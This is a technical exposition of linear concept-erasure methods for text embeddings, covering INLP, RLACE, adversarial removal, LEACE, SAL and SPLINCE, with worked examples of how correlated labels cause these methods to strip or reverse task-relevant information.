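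The test would also have to include images. Waterbirds pastes birds onto backgrounds, so one can put the same bird on land and on water and compute d as for "!!". If the overlap at p = 0.9 were as large for birds and backgrounds as for contradiction and exclamation marks, the overlap could not explain why removal works better on images.

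## Removal with a trained concept classifier, and why it takes main-task information too

To find the direction to delete for "!!", one can add the marks to a text and see how its embedding moves. Few other concepts allow this, so most removal methods learn the direction from labelled examples, usually by training a probe for the spurious concept. This works well when the concept label and the main-task label are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, information about contradiction helps the probe predict the marks, so the method may delete that information too.

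### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). It aims for *linear guardedness*, the state in which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess of the more common label. For "!!", it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the marks from the embeddings, and take its unit direction v₁.
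2. Replace every embedding z with (I − v₁v₁ᵀ)z. The probe now gives all texts the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the edited embeddings and project out its weights as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.
5. Refit the last linear layer of the main-task classifier on the edited embeddings.

The *null space* of a probe is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Step 2 moves every embedding into this space. Each new probe's weights are perpendicular to those of the earlier probes, so n rounds delete n dimensions if the concept is binary.

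INLP needs several rounds because a concept can be encoded in many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues first tested it on word embeddings, where a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he", only reduced it to 80.7%. After all 35 rounds, a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but a linear output layer could not use the remaining gender information.

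They also predicted people's professions from short biographies, using the [CLS] vector of a BERT model without fine-tuning. They ran 300 rounds to remove gender, a lot for a vector with 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and their measure of the gap in how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

Removing a concept may not take so many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) deleted a single direction from word embeddings, the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. This gave about the same linear guardedness as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

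### How INLP deletes the main-task direction

Let the embedding be z = (a, s), with a = ±1 for contradiction and s = ±1 for the marks. The training correlation is p = 0.9. Suppose the first probe is perfect and finds the direction (0, 1). INLP deletes this direction, and every embedding becomes (a, 0). The embedding no longer contains information about the marks but still contains all the information about contradiction, so INLP should stop here.

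INLP then trains a new probe, which can still predict the marks from a because nine in ten contradictions have them. This probe gets 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so the second round deletes a and nothing remains. INLP stops only when nothing in the embedding predicts the spurious label, and when the labels are correlated, the main-task direction always predicts it.

Holstege and colleagues saw this in their 20-dimensional artificial data. When the correlation between the two features was 0.8, INLP removed directions that mixed them, including one that predicted the main-task label better than the spurious label, and little main-task information was left.

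They also found that INLP got worse as the training set grew, so collecting more data with the same correlation does not help. More data makes it easier to detect that the main-task direction predicts the spurious label. In a small sample, INLP may miss this weaker signal and stop before it removes that direction.

A better remedy is to train each probe on examples from a single main-task class. If all the texts are contradictions, the main-task label cannot help the probe to predict the marks. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed this refinement for a different reason, to hide the concept within each class as well as overall. They used it in an experiment on tweets, where the main task was to predict positive or negative sentiment and the concept to remove was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English:

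| Share of African American English among positive tweets | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy before INLP | 76% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Sentiment accuracy after INLP | 75% | 74% | 66% | 67% |
| Gap between groups before INLP (percentage points) | 19 | 29 | 38 | 45 |
| Gap between groups after INLP (percentage points) | 16 | 22 | 24 | 15 |

The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier identifies a sentiment correctly. Removing dialect should lower accuracy somewhat, because the 84% at the strongest correlation comes partly from using dialect as a shortcut. But accuracy was 76% when dialect was no help, so a classifier that doesn't use dialect should reach about 76% at every correlation. An accuracy of 67% suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment.

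Entanglement is one possible reason this happened even with probes trained within one class. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to a hidden layer that they had trained on the same correlated tweets, so training may already have put dialect and sentiment on overlapping directions, which choosing better examples for the probe cannot undo.

### RLACE: choosing the projection in a single game

INLP picks one direction at a time and never revises its choice. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for all the directions together. It fixes their number, k, in advance and then solves a minimax problem:

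max over P, min over w and b, of Σ ℓ(y_sp, wᵀPz + b).

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, P is a projection that deletes k directions, and w and b are the weights and constant of a probe. Training alternates between improving the probe on the current edited embeddings and changing P to increase the probe's loss.

The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the set of allowed matrices awkward to search. RLACE therefore relaxes the problem during training by also allowing matrices that shrink some directions without removing them, then converts the result to a projection at the end.

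This avoids INLP's long series of deletions, but the game still involves only the spurious label. In the example with z = (a, s) and p = 0.9, the average embedding is (0.8, 1) for texts with the marks and (−0.8, −1) for texts without them. A logistic probe can exploit any difference between the averages, so with k = 1 the best P deletes the direction (0.8, 1). The embedding then retains only a multiple of

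a − 0.8s.

A contradiction now scores 1.8 without the marks and only 0.2 with them. RLACE has kept some information about contradiction, but the marks now count as evidence against it. Deleting only (0, 1) would have been better for the main task, but the probe could then have predicted the marks from a.

This reversal seems to occur in practice. Holstege and colleagues noticed that, after INLP, RLACE or LEACE (which computes its edit with a formula), classifiers did much worse on the kinds of images that were more common in training. A classifier that uses a shortcut in the usual way does better on those images.

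### Adversarial removal during training

INLP and RLACE leave the language model as it is. *Adversarial removal* trains the model itself to produce embeddings from which a probe cannot predict the concept. The probe and the model have opposing objectives:

- The probe minimises L_sp, its loss in predicting the spurious label.
- The model and its main-task classifier minimise L_mt − L_sp, where L_mt is the main-task loss.

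Developers usually implement this with a *gradient-reversal layer* between the embedding and the probe. The layer leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Each training step therefore improves the probe and also changes the embedding to make the probe's task harder. A larger λ gives more weight to removal.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg examined how much information about an attribute remains after adversarial training. As Ravfogel and colleagues summarise the result, an attribute could appear well hidden during training, yet other classifiers with the same architecture as the adversary could often still extract it. A likely reason is that the adversary is trained on embeddings that change at every step, while a new classifier is trained on the final, fixed embeddings.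 Low adversary accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

Correlated labels add a further problem. At p = 0.9, the probe could still reach 90% accuracy on an embedding that encoded only contradiction. Lowering that accuracy to 50% would require damaging the main-task information, so the two parts of the objective conflict even if the model has removed every trace of the marks.

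### Why a probe uses features it does not need

So far, the probe has used contradiction because it helped to predict the marks. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use main-task features even if they add nothing to its accuracy. Their Lemma 3.1 makes four assumptions:

- The embedding is frozen and has two separate parts, z_mt for the main-task concept and z_sp for the spurious one.
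- A linear probe that reads only z_sp can predict the spurious label perfectly on the training data. Call the best such probe the clean probe.
- Training finds the *max-margin* probe, the one whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The embeddings are centred, so the boundary passes through the origin.
- For the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, its *margin points*, a linear classifier can also predict the spurious label from z_mt alone.

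According to the lemma, the max-margin probe then gives z_mt a non-zero weight. The third assumption is less unusual than it looks, since logistic regression on perfectly separable data approaches the max-margin solution if training continues long enough. The correlation enters through the fourth assumption, which holds, for example, if all the margin points are aligned examples.

The proof rotates the clean probe's weights by a small angle θ towards z_mt without changing their length. This multiplies the old distance of each margin point from the boundary by cos θ, a loss roughly proportional to θ². But z_mt adds a distance proportional to sin θ, which is roughly θ, so for a small enough angle the gain is larger than the loss. All other examples were further from the boundary, so a small loss still leaves them outside the old margin. The rotated probe therefore has a larger margin, and the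 clean probe cannot be the max-margin one.

An example with four training texts shows this. Each text is a point (contradiction, marks), with the aligned texts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the conflicting ones at (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The clean probe, with weights (0, 1), classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (0.45, 0.89) also classifies them correctly, but with a margin of 1.34. Max-margin training therefore produces the second probe, which is tilted towards contradiction much like the inaccurate probe in the earlier two-dimensional example.

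The lemma depends on very few examples. Kumar and colleagues show that when z_sp is a single number, the fourth assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. If we moved one conflicting text from (−1, 2) to (−1, 1), the clean probe would become the max-margin one. In a dataset with thousands of conflicting examples, some may well lie that close to the boundary.

But ordinary probes can tilt even then. If z = (a, s) again, with p = 0.9, and logistic regression starts from zero weights, the first gradient step moves the weights along (0.8, 1), so the probe gives a almost as much weight as s. Long training would remove this tilt, but early stopping or strong regularisation would preserve some of it. The lemma covers only one cause of a tilted probe, and probably not the most common one.

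### From a tilted probe to a damaged embedding

Theorem 3.2 takes the lemma's assumptions and works out what INLP does with such a probe. Let ŵ_mt and ŵ_sp be the two parts of the probe's weights after division by their total length. The first round changes the main-task part of the embedding to

z_mt − (ŵ_mt·z_mt + ŵ_sp·z_sp)ŵ_mt.

The main-task part now depends on z_sp. By the same calculation, the spurious part now depends on z_mt. Kumar and colleagues call this *mixing*.

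With the four texts above, the new contradiction coordinate is 0.8a − 0.4s, where a and s are now the two coordinates of any text. For a subtle contradiction with a = 0.5, the new coordinate is 1.2 without the marks (s = −2) and −0.4 with them (s = 2). Before INLP, a classifier that uses only the sign of the contradiction coordinate is right in both cases. After one round, it is wrong when the marks are present.

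Further rounds cannot reverse the damage, because a projection maps different embeddings to the same point. The theorem also covers a probe that uses z_mt alone. In that case, INLP would remove main-task information and leave the spurious part unchanged, but Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely.

According to the theorem's last claim, INLP can eventually erase the whole embedding. Each round shortens the embedding, provided that the new probe's direction is not a combination of earlier ones and that the embedding has a nonzero component along it. With a binary concept, each round removes one dimension, so enough rounds leave only zeros. Stopping early enough would prevent this, but INLP continues because correlated main-task information still predicts the concept. In the example with four texts, if aligned texts make up 90% of the data, the line that remains after the first round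 still predicts the marks with 90% accuracy, so the second round removes it.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) edits embeddings using the gradients of a non-linear probe, so that the edits do not reduce the number of dimensions. This may preserve more of the embedding, but the probe is still trained without information about which features belong to the main task. If the concept and the task are correlated, the probe could still rely on main-task features.

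### Why adversarial training can keep the concept

Theorem 3.3 concerns adversarial removal. Kumar and colleagues again freeze an embedding with two separate parts, z_mt and z_sp, and train only a linear layer on top of it. The main-task classifier takes as input a single number ζ from this layer, which would ideally depend only on z_mt. The theorem assumes that z_mt predicts the main-task label perfectly, that z_sp predicts the spurious label perfectly, and that z_sp also predicts the main-task label on the margin points of the clean main-task classifier.

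This is the situation of Lemma 3.1 with the two concepts swapped, so a layer that mixes a little of z_sp into ζ gives the main-task classifier a larger margin than the ideal layer. Both layers classify every training text correctly, so ζ has the same sign for each text under either layer. The adversarial probe multiplies ζ by a number β and predicts from the sign of the product, so its accuracy is also the same for both. Its accuracy therefore can't be used to detect that the first layer mixes in z_sp.

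The second part of the theorem compares the full training objectives under two additional assumptions. The first is that the main-task and spurious labels agree on the margin points of the clean main-task classifier. The second is that z_sp predicts the main-task label on those points better than it predicts the spurious label on the adversary's margin points, scaled by the size of β. Mixing in a little of z_sp then increases the main-task margin by more than it helps the adversary. This improves the combined objective, so training would move away from the ideal layer even if it started there.

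The first part of the theorem seems more useful in practice, because it explains why an adversary can fail to detect a concept that is still in the embedding. The second part depends on the balance between two gains, and a larger λ would require a stronger assumption. Both parts also assume that the adversary reads a single number, whereas a real adversary takes the whole embedding as input. The theorem shows that the ideal layer is not a stable solution, but it doesn't predict where training ends up.

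All of these proofs assume that the embedding is frozen and its two parts are separate. The failures are more striking because these conditions are unusually favourable for removal, but fine-tuned BERT's embeddings may not divide into two such parts. The proofs also do not predict how much accuracy a real classifier would lose. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these restrictions.

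### The clean-classifier test

They used four datasets and varied the correlation between the labels in each:

| Dataset | Main-task concept | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise | Negation words in the hypothesis |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Gender of the author |
| Twitter-AAE | Positive or negative sentiment | Race of the author, estimated from words and location |
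| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Length of the sentence |

For the first three, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on samples of 10,000 examples. For Synthetic-Text, they added up the word embeddings of each sentence.

It is normally hard to tell whether a removal method has deleted the right features, because nobody knows exactly which features the classifier used. Kumar and colleagues got around this by training a *clean classifier* only on examples with one value of the spurious concept, such as sentence pairs that all lack negation words. Because the concept never varies, it doesn't help the classifier predict the labels. They then ran INLP on data in which the concept does vary. A good removal method should not change a clean classifier's predictions.

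INLP failed this test badly. On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every correlation above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% at those correlations. On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every correlation, and it fell faster at higher correlations.

The choice of concept is unlikely to explain the MultiNLI result. Negation is a real part of some contradictions, but that is equally true at a correlation of 0.5, where the classifier did not collapse. A more serious objection is that Kumar and colleagues kept the main-task classifier frozen in these experiments, while INLP as originally proposed refits it at the end. Some of the lost accuracy could come from a classifier that no longer fits the edited embeddings.

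Holstege and colleagues ran a similar test with a clean BERT model and "!!", but they refit the last layer. The older methods still lost more main-task accuracy as the correlation rose, so a mismatch between the classifier and the embedding probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

Stopping INLP when main-task accuracy starts to fall, to avoid the collapse, can leave a classifier that relies more on the concept than the original did. Synthetic-Text allows a direct check, because one can change a sentence's length without changing whether it contains a number word. At a correlation of 0.8, main-task accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP, as one would expect from mixing.

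### The spuriousness score

For most concepts, one cannot edit the text like this. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a *spuriousness score* that needs only labelled test examples. It compares a classifier f with a clean classifier on the conflicting groups:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc_clean|.

Acc_f and Acc_clean are the accuracies of f and the clean classifier on conflicting examples. A score of 0 means that f is as accurate as the clean classifier on these examples, and a classifier that used only the marks would score 1.

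The BERT results of Holstege and colleagues provide the numbers for an example. After standard training at p = 0.9, accuracy in the two conflicting groups averaged 51.9%. The model trained at p = 0.5 can stand in for a clean classifier, since the marks were uninformative in its training data. It scored 87.2% and 81.9% on the same groups, an average of 84.5%. The spuriousness score is therefore

|1 − 51.9/84.5| = 0.39.

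On Synthetic-Text, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the sentence length, so it tracks reliance on the concept. But it can mislead when a removal method has destroyed main-task information. A classifier that guesses at random gets 50% of conflicting examples right and scores 0.41, slightly worse than BERT in this example, although it doesn't use the marks. The two can be distinguished by their accuracy on aligned examples, which was over 96% for BERT and would be 50% for the random classifier.

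Kumar and colleagues also used the spuriousness score to test adversarial removal, after choosing the adversarial strength that removed the concept best. On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower score than standard training at every correlation, but the score was still well above zero. The probe's accuracy levelled off near the value of the correlation instead of falling to 50%. We would expect this if only main-task information remained, but the spuriousness score showed that the classifier was still using negation.

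The results on the other datasets were worse. Adversarial removal produced no significant improvement on either Twitter dataset. On Synthetic-Text, standard training already had a score of zero, and adversarial training raised it. Kumar and colleagues also started the method from a clean classifier. The classifier's score was low for the first six iterations and then rose, so the method introduced the reliance it was supposed to remove.

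These experiments cover only INLP and adversarial removal, but Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any other probe-based method will fail in similar ways. The reversed marks in the RLACE example fit this conjecture, though the damage there is milder than a complete collapse.

### Consequences for amnesic probing

Some researchers remove concepts to find out whether a model uses them, rather than to improve the model. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a concept with INLP and measured how much the model's performance dropped. A large drop was supposed to show that the model had been using the concept.

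The clean classifiers did not use negation, gender or race, yet their accuracy fell sharply after INLP. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that they depended on these concepts. Comparing this drop with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions does not solve the problem, because random directions are much less likely to contain main-task information than the directions found by a probe trained on correlated data.

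The absence of a drop is not conclusive either, since the probe may have missed part of the concept. The inference is safest when the two labels are uncorrelated in the probe's training data, because contradiction then does not help the probe predict the marks. Discarding aligned examples until all four groups are the same size often achieves this, but it requires labels for both concepts and enough conflicting examples. At p = 0.9, it would reduce the 50,000 sentence pairs of Holstege and colleagues to 10,000.

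## Closed-form linear erasure and the task information it loses

INLP and RLACE train probes to find what to delete. This training is unnecessary, because a few averages determine whether a linear probe can learn a concept, and a formula can compute the edit from those averages. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves this and derives least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the smallest edit that prevents linear probes from learning a concept. When the spurious-concept and main-task labels are correlated, however, erasing the spurious concept this completely also removes main-task information and can turn "!!" into evidence against contradiction.

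### Why equal averages hide a concept

Let μ₁ be the average embedding of the texts with "!!", μ₀ the average of those without, and π the share of texts with the marks. The covariance between the embedding and the spurious label is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of z:

c_sp = Cov(z, y_sp) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

It is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

Suppose texts with and without the marks have the same average embedding. A linear probe gives each text the score wᵀz + b, so its average score is also the same for both groups. The logistic loss is convex, so the average loss within each group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the common average therefore can't increase the loss. Giving every text the same score is a constant guess, so no linear probe can beat the best constant guess.

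Now suppose the averages differ. Start from the best constant guess, with w = 0 and σ(b) = π. The gradient of the average logistic loss with respect to w is

E[(π − y_sp)z] = −c_sp.

A small step along c_sp lowers the loss, so some linear probe does better than the constant guess. Linear guardedness is therefore equivalent to zero covariance. Belrose and colleagues proved this equivalence for concepts with any number of classes and for all convex losses.

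The guarantee applies to a linear classifier's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding equals 1 for three quarters of the marked texts and −3 for the rest, while it equals −1 for three quarters of the unmarked texts and 3 for the rest. Both groups average zero, so the embedding is linearly guarded, yet a threshold at zero separates marked from unmarked texts with 75% accuracy. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero. Such lopsided distributions may be rare in practice, but a probe accuracy slightly above chance does not prove that the erasure failed.

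### Which direction to delete

An edit z → Pz + b changes the covariance from c_sp to Pc_sp, so it achieves linear guardedness if and only if Pc_sp = 0, that is, if the kernel of P contains c_sp. For "!!", deleting one direction out of 768 is enough, even if many directions carry information about the marks. A concept with k classes requires deleting at most k − 1 directions.

This explains why deleting the difference between two averages worked about as well on word embeddings as 35 rounds of INLP. With a least-squares probe, INLP deletes the vector Σ⁻¹c_sp, where Σ is the covariance matrix of z. This vector is the best direction for detecting the marks, but it usually isn't parallel to c_sp, so deleting it leaves some covariance and INLP needs another round.

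Every projection that deletes only c_sp can be written as

z → z − (fᵀ(z − μ)) c_sp, with fᵀc_sp = 1,

where μ is the average embedding and f is a vector of weights. All these projections move embeddings along the same line. The choice of f determines only how far each text moves.

### The smallest edit

The average squared distance that the embeddings move is fᵀΣf multiplied by the squared length of c_sp. LEACE minimises it subject to fᵀc_sp = 1. At the minimum, Σf must be a multiple of c_sp, which gives

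f = Σ⁻¹c_sp / (c_spᵀΣ⁻¹c_sp).

LEACE thus moves a text's embedding in proportion to the least-squares probe's prediction of whether the text has the marks. Equivalently, each coordinate of the edited embedding is what remains after regressing the original coordinate on this prediction. Belrose and colleagues show that no other linear edit achieves guardedness with a smaller average change.

They write the same edit in three steps:

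1. Whiten the embeddings: subtract the average and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2). All directions then have the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Delete the direction Wc_sp with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by the inverse of W and add the average back.

In one line, this is

z → z − W⁺ P_W W(z − μ),

where P_W is the orthogonal projection onto Wc_sp. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which also works if some directions of the embedding never vary.

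LEACE is generally an *oblique projection*, meaning that the vectors it keeps are not all perpendicular to the direction it deletes. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in its own range, but guardedness does not fix the range, so an oblique projection can use one that lies closer to the data.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with an example that also applies to contradiction and "!!". Let a and s be independent and equal to ±1, and let the embedding be (a, a + s). Only the second coordinate is correlated with s, so an orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, giving (a, 0) and an average squared change of 2. LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the first, giving (a, a) and an average squared change of 1.

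### SAL and mean projection

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen introduced in 2023, uses the same covariances without whitening. It finds the main directions of the covariance matrix between the embedding and the concept labels, then deletes them with an orthogonal projection. Mean projection deletes the difference between two class averages. For a binary concept, the two methods are identical because both delete c_sp and use an f proportional to c_sp. They achieve linear guardedness, but they don't account for correlations between the embedding's coordinates, so they move the embeddings further than necessary.

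Belrose and colleagues tested how much this matters by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. They edited the layers in order because an edit to one layer changes the inputs to the next. For LLaMA 7B, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. SAL raised the loss more than LEACE did in all seven models. However, their version of SAL also lacked the constant that keeps the average embedding unchanged, which could account for some of the difference.

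Oblique projections can make vectors longer. In early experiments, LEACE made the embeddings at some layers grow until the model failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The mixture still achieves guardedness because both matrices map c_sp to zero.

These methods are also useful for amnesic probing. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some of the information. LEACE removed all the linear information by deleting 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech, because the damage from removing them peaked in layer 6 with INLP and in layer 11 with LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also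 proposes replacing INLP with one of these more targeted methods. When labels are correlated, though, deleting even one dimension can remove information about a different concept.

### How the marks change sign

Suppose the embedding has two normally distributed coordinates, z = (z_sp, z_mt), each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.8. The spurious label depends only on z_sp, and the main-task label depends only on z_mt.

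Texts with a high z_sp also tend to have a high z_mt. The covariance with y_sp therefore points along (1, 0.8), and not along (1, 0) as one might expect. The least-squares prediction of y_sp uses z_sp alone. Regressing each coordinate on z_sp and keeping the remainder gives

(z_sp, z_mt) → (0, z_mt − 0.8z_sp).

In the training data, z_mt − 0.8z_sp is independent of z_sp, so even a non-linear probe could not predict the marks from it, and the erasure is perfect by the standard of guardedness. But the formula still contains z_sp with a negative sign. This score correlates positively with contradiction, so a refitted classifier will give it a positive weight and treat the marks as evidence *against* contradiction, as in the RLACE example.

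Suppose now that the test set is balanced and the coordinates are independent, and that a text is a contradiction if z_mt is positive and has the marks if z_sp is positive. With a threshold at zero, the classifier gets every conflicting example right. For instance, a contradiction without the marks has a positive z_mt and a negative z_sp, and both raise the score. A contradiction with the marks gets a positive score only if z_mt is greater than 0.8z_sp, which is true 57% of the time. Accuracy is therefore 57% in the aligned groups, 100% in the conflicting groups and 78.5% on average. A classifier that used z_mt alone would make no errors.

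Any matrix that maps (1, 0.8) to zero leaves only multiples of z_mt − 0.8z_sp, so neither a different projection nor refitting the classifier on balanced data would help.

The same reversal can occur in larger embeddings. Let a and s be ±1 for contradiction and the marks, with each value equally common. Suppose that a classifier's score averages αa + βs in each of the four groups. Its covariance with s is α(2p − 1) + β, and guardedness requires this to be zero:

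β = −(2p − 1)α.

A score that rises with contradiction must therefore fall when the marks are present if p is above 0.5. The score's negative weight on the marks is 80% as large as its weight on contradiction at p = 0.9, and 20% as large at p = 0.6. This problem comes from requiring linear guardedness on correlated data, so a better algorithm for achieving guardedness cannot remove it.

As with INLP, one remedy is to use data in which the labels are uncorrelated, or to weight the four groups equally. In the example, c_sp would then point along (1, 0), and LEACE would leave z_mt unchanged. Joint subspace estimation (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to separate the two directions while estimating them.

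### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE also weakens the main-task signal. In the example, it changes the covariance with y_mt from (0.8, 1) to (0, 0.36), in the same units. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed a projection that prevents this loss. They called it SPLICE in the preprint and SPLINCE ("Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation") in the published version.

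Write c_mt for the covariance between z and the main-task label. SPLINCE minimises the average squared change subject to two constraints:

- Pc_sp = 0, so the kernel contains the covariance with the spurious label.
- Pc_mt = c_mt, so the range contains the covariance with the main-task label.

In terms of the earlier formula, the second constraint means fᵀc_mt = 0. The distance that a text moves must be uncorrelated with whether it is a contradiction. To find f, first subtract a multiple of c_mt from c_sp:

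d = c_sp − κc_mt, where κ = (c_mtᵀΣ⁻¹c_sp) / (c_mtᵀΣ⁻¹c_mt).

Then set f = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹c_sp). If κ is zero, this is LEACE.

For labels with more than two classes, the general formula is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The columns of U are a basis for the whitened directions perpendicular to the covariances with y_sp. The columns of V are a basis for the range, which is spanned by the whitened covariances with y_mt and every direction perpendicular to both sets of covariances.

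The constraints contradict each other if c_mt is a multiple of c_sp, since P cannot both delete and preserve the same direction. This happens, for example, when both concepts lie on a single direction of the embedding. If the covariances are almost parallel, a solution exists, but it has to stretch the small difference between their directions.

The methods give the following results in the two-dimensional example, with e standing for z_mt − 0.8z_sp:

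| Method | Edited embedding | Average squared change | Share of squared task covariance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0, e) | 1.64 | 8% |
| SAL or mean projection | (−0.49e, 0.61e) | 1.78 | 5% |
| SPLINCE | (2.22e, 2.78e) | 4.56 | 100% |

SPLINCE keeps the task covariance by making e larger, but e still contains −0.8z_sp, so the marks still count against contradiction. It preserves the linear relation between the embedding and the main-task label in the training data, which is weaker than preserving the main-task concept.

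The last column gives only the squared length of the covariance vector. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving this length is generally a weaker requirement than SPLINCE's, because a vector can change direction while keeping its length. The losses can be larger than in the example. In one comparison by Holstege and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.9, LEACE kept about 7% of the squared task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%.

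### Why refitting can cancel the difference

Theorem 2 of the SPLINCE paper limits how much choosing a better range can help. If two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers fitted without regularisation to each projection's embeddings make identical predictions.

The proof is short. For any z, the difference z − P₂z lies in the kernel of P₂, and so also in the kernel of P₁. It follows that P₁z = P₁P₂z. If a classifier on the first embedding has weights w, its score is

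wᵀP₁z = (P₁ᵀw)ᵀP₂z,

so a classifier on the second embedding with weights P₁ᵀw gives every text the same score. The argument also works in the other direction. The two embeddings therefore allow exactly the same linear classifiers, and fitting them to the same data with the same loss leads to the same predictions, provided that the best predictions are unique.

When the spurious concept is binary, LEACE, mean projection and SPLINCE all have the same kernel. The choice between them therefore makes no difference to a classifier refitted without regularisation, despite SPLINCE's extra constraint and LEACE's smaller edit.

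The range does matter if the classifier is regularised. A common penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it is larger when the classifier uses a feature that the projection has shrunk, which needs a larger weight. To produce the score e in the example, a classifier needs squared weights that add up to 1 after LEACE, 1.64 after SAL and 0.08 after SPLINCE. The penalty for using the remaining task information is therefore smallest after SPLINCE. In this example, SPLINCE also reduces the penalty for using the reversed score.

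The range also matters if the layers after the edit aren't retrained. Their weights fit the original embeddings, so they can't compensate for a shrunken or rotated signal. This is usually the case when someone edits a language model and keeps its original output layer. The range also affects the distances between text embeddings, which search and clustering rely on.

Keeping the original classifier after erasure can reduce bias more than refitting it. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of biographies, the gap in how often a classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier raised it to 0.158. Guardedness equalises the average embeddings of men and women overall but not within each profession, and a new classifier can use the remaining differences.

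### Tests of SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on two classification tasks. The first was to predict profession from the short biographies in Bias in Bios after removing gender. The second was to recognise toxic texts in several languages after removing language information. SPLINCE did better than the other projections when the labels were strongly correlated, but the gaps vanished with weak regularisation. On the full Bias in Bios dataset, the methods did not differ after refitting. We would expect these results from Theorem 2.

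The other two tests used language models whose output layer remained fixed. In the profession data, a noun can make "she" or "he" more likely for two reasons. "Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, whereas "nurse" is only stereotypically associated with women. The aim is to remove the stereotype and keep the factual information. Holstege and colleagues measured the influence of each with a regression on the odds of the two pronouns. They report exponentiated coefficients, so 1 means no influence and 10 means that a one-unit increase in the gender score multiplies the odds by ten.

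| Llama 3 8B | Coefficient for factual gender | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.02 | 2.95 |
| After LEACE | 7.68 | 2.04 |
| After SPLINCE | 13.43 | 2.60 |

On the regression's logarithmic scale, LEACE kept 69% of the factual effect and SPLINCE kept 88%. On Llama 2, the factual coefficient rose above its original value. Preserving a covariance in the embedding evidently does not guarantee that the model's predictions stay the same, because the covariance is an average over texts, while the output layer processes each edited embedding separately.

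Winobias tests whether a model can work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. Some of its sentences match gender stereotypes about occupations, and others contradict them. SPLINCE again did better than the baselines at removing bias without harming task performance. But it failed when Holstege and colleagues applied it to several layers in the middle of the network, possibly because later layers transform the edited vectors non-linearly, so a covariance preserved in one layer need not survive to the output. The stretching may also contribute by producing vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training. Belrose and colleagues had a similar problem with vectors that grew under LEACE, although LEACE has no constraint that forces it to stretch anything.

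### Removing source and language from documents

Linear erasure can work very well on text under favourable conditions. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to stop document embeddings from grouping texts by source. Without this step, clustering politicians' tweets together with summaries of bills may separate the tweets from the bills instead of grouping both by topic.

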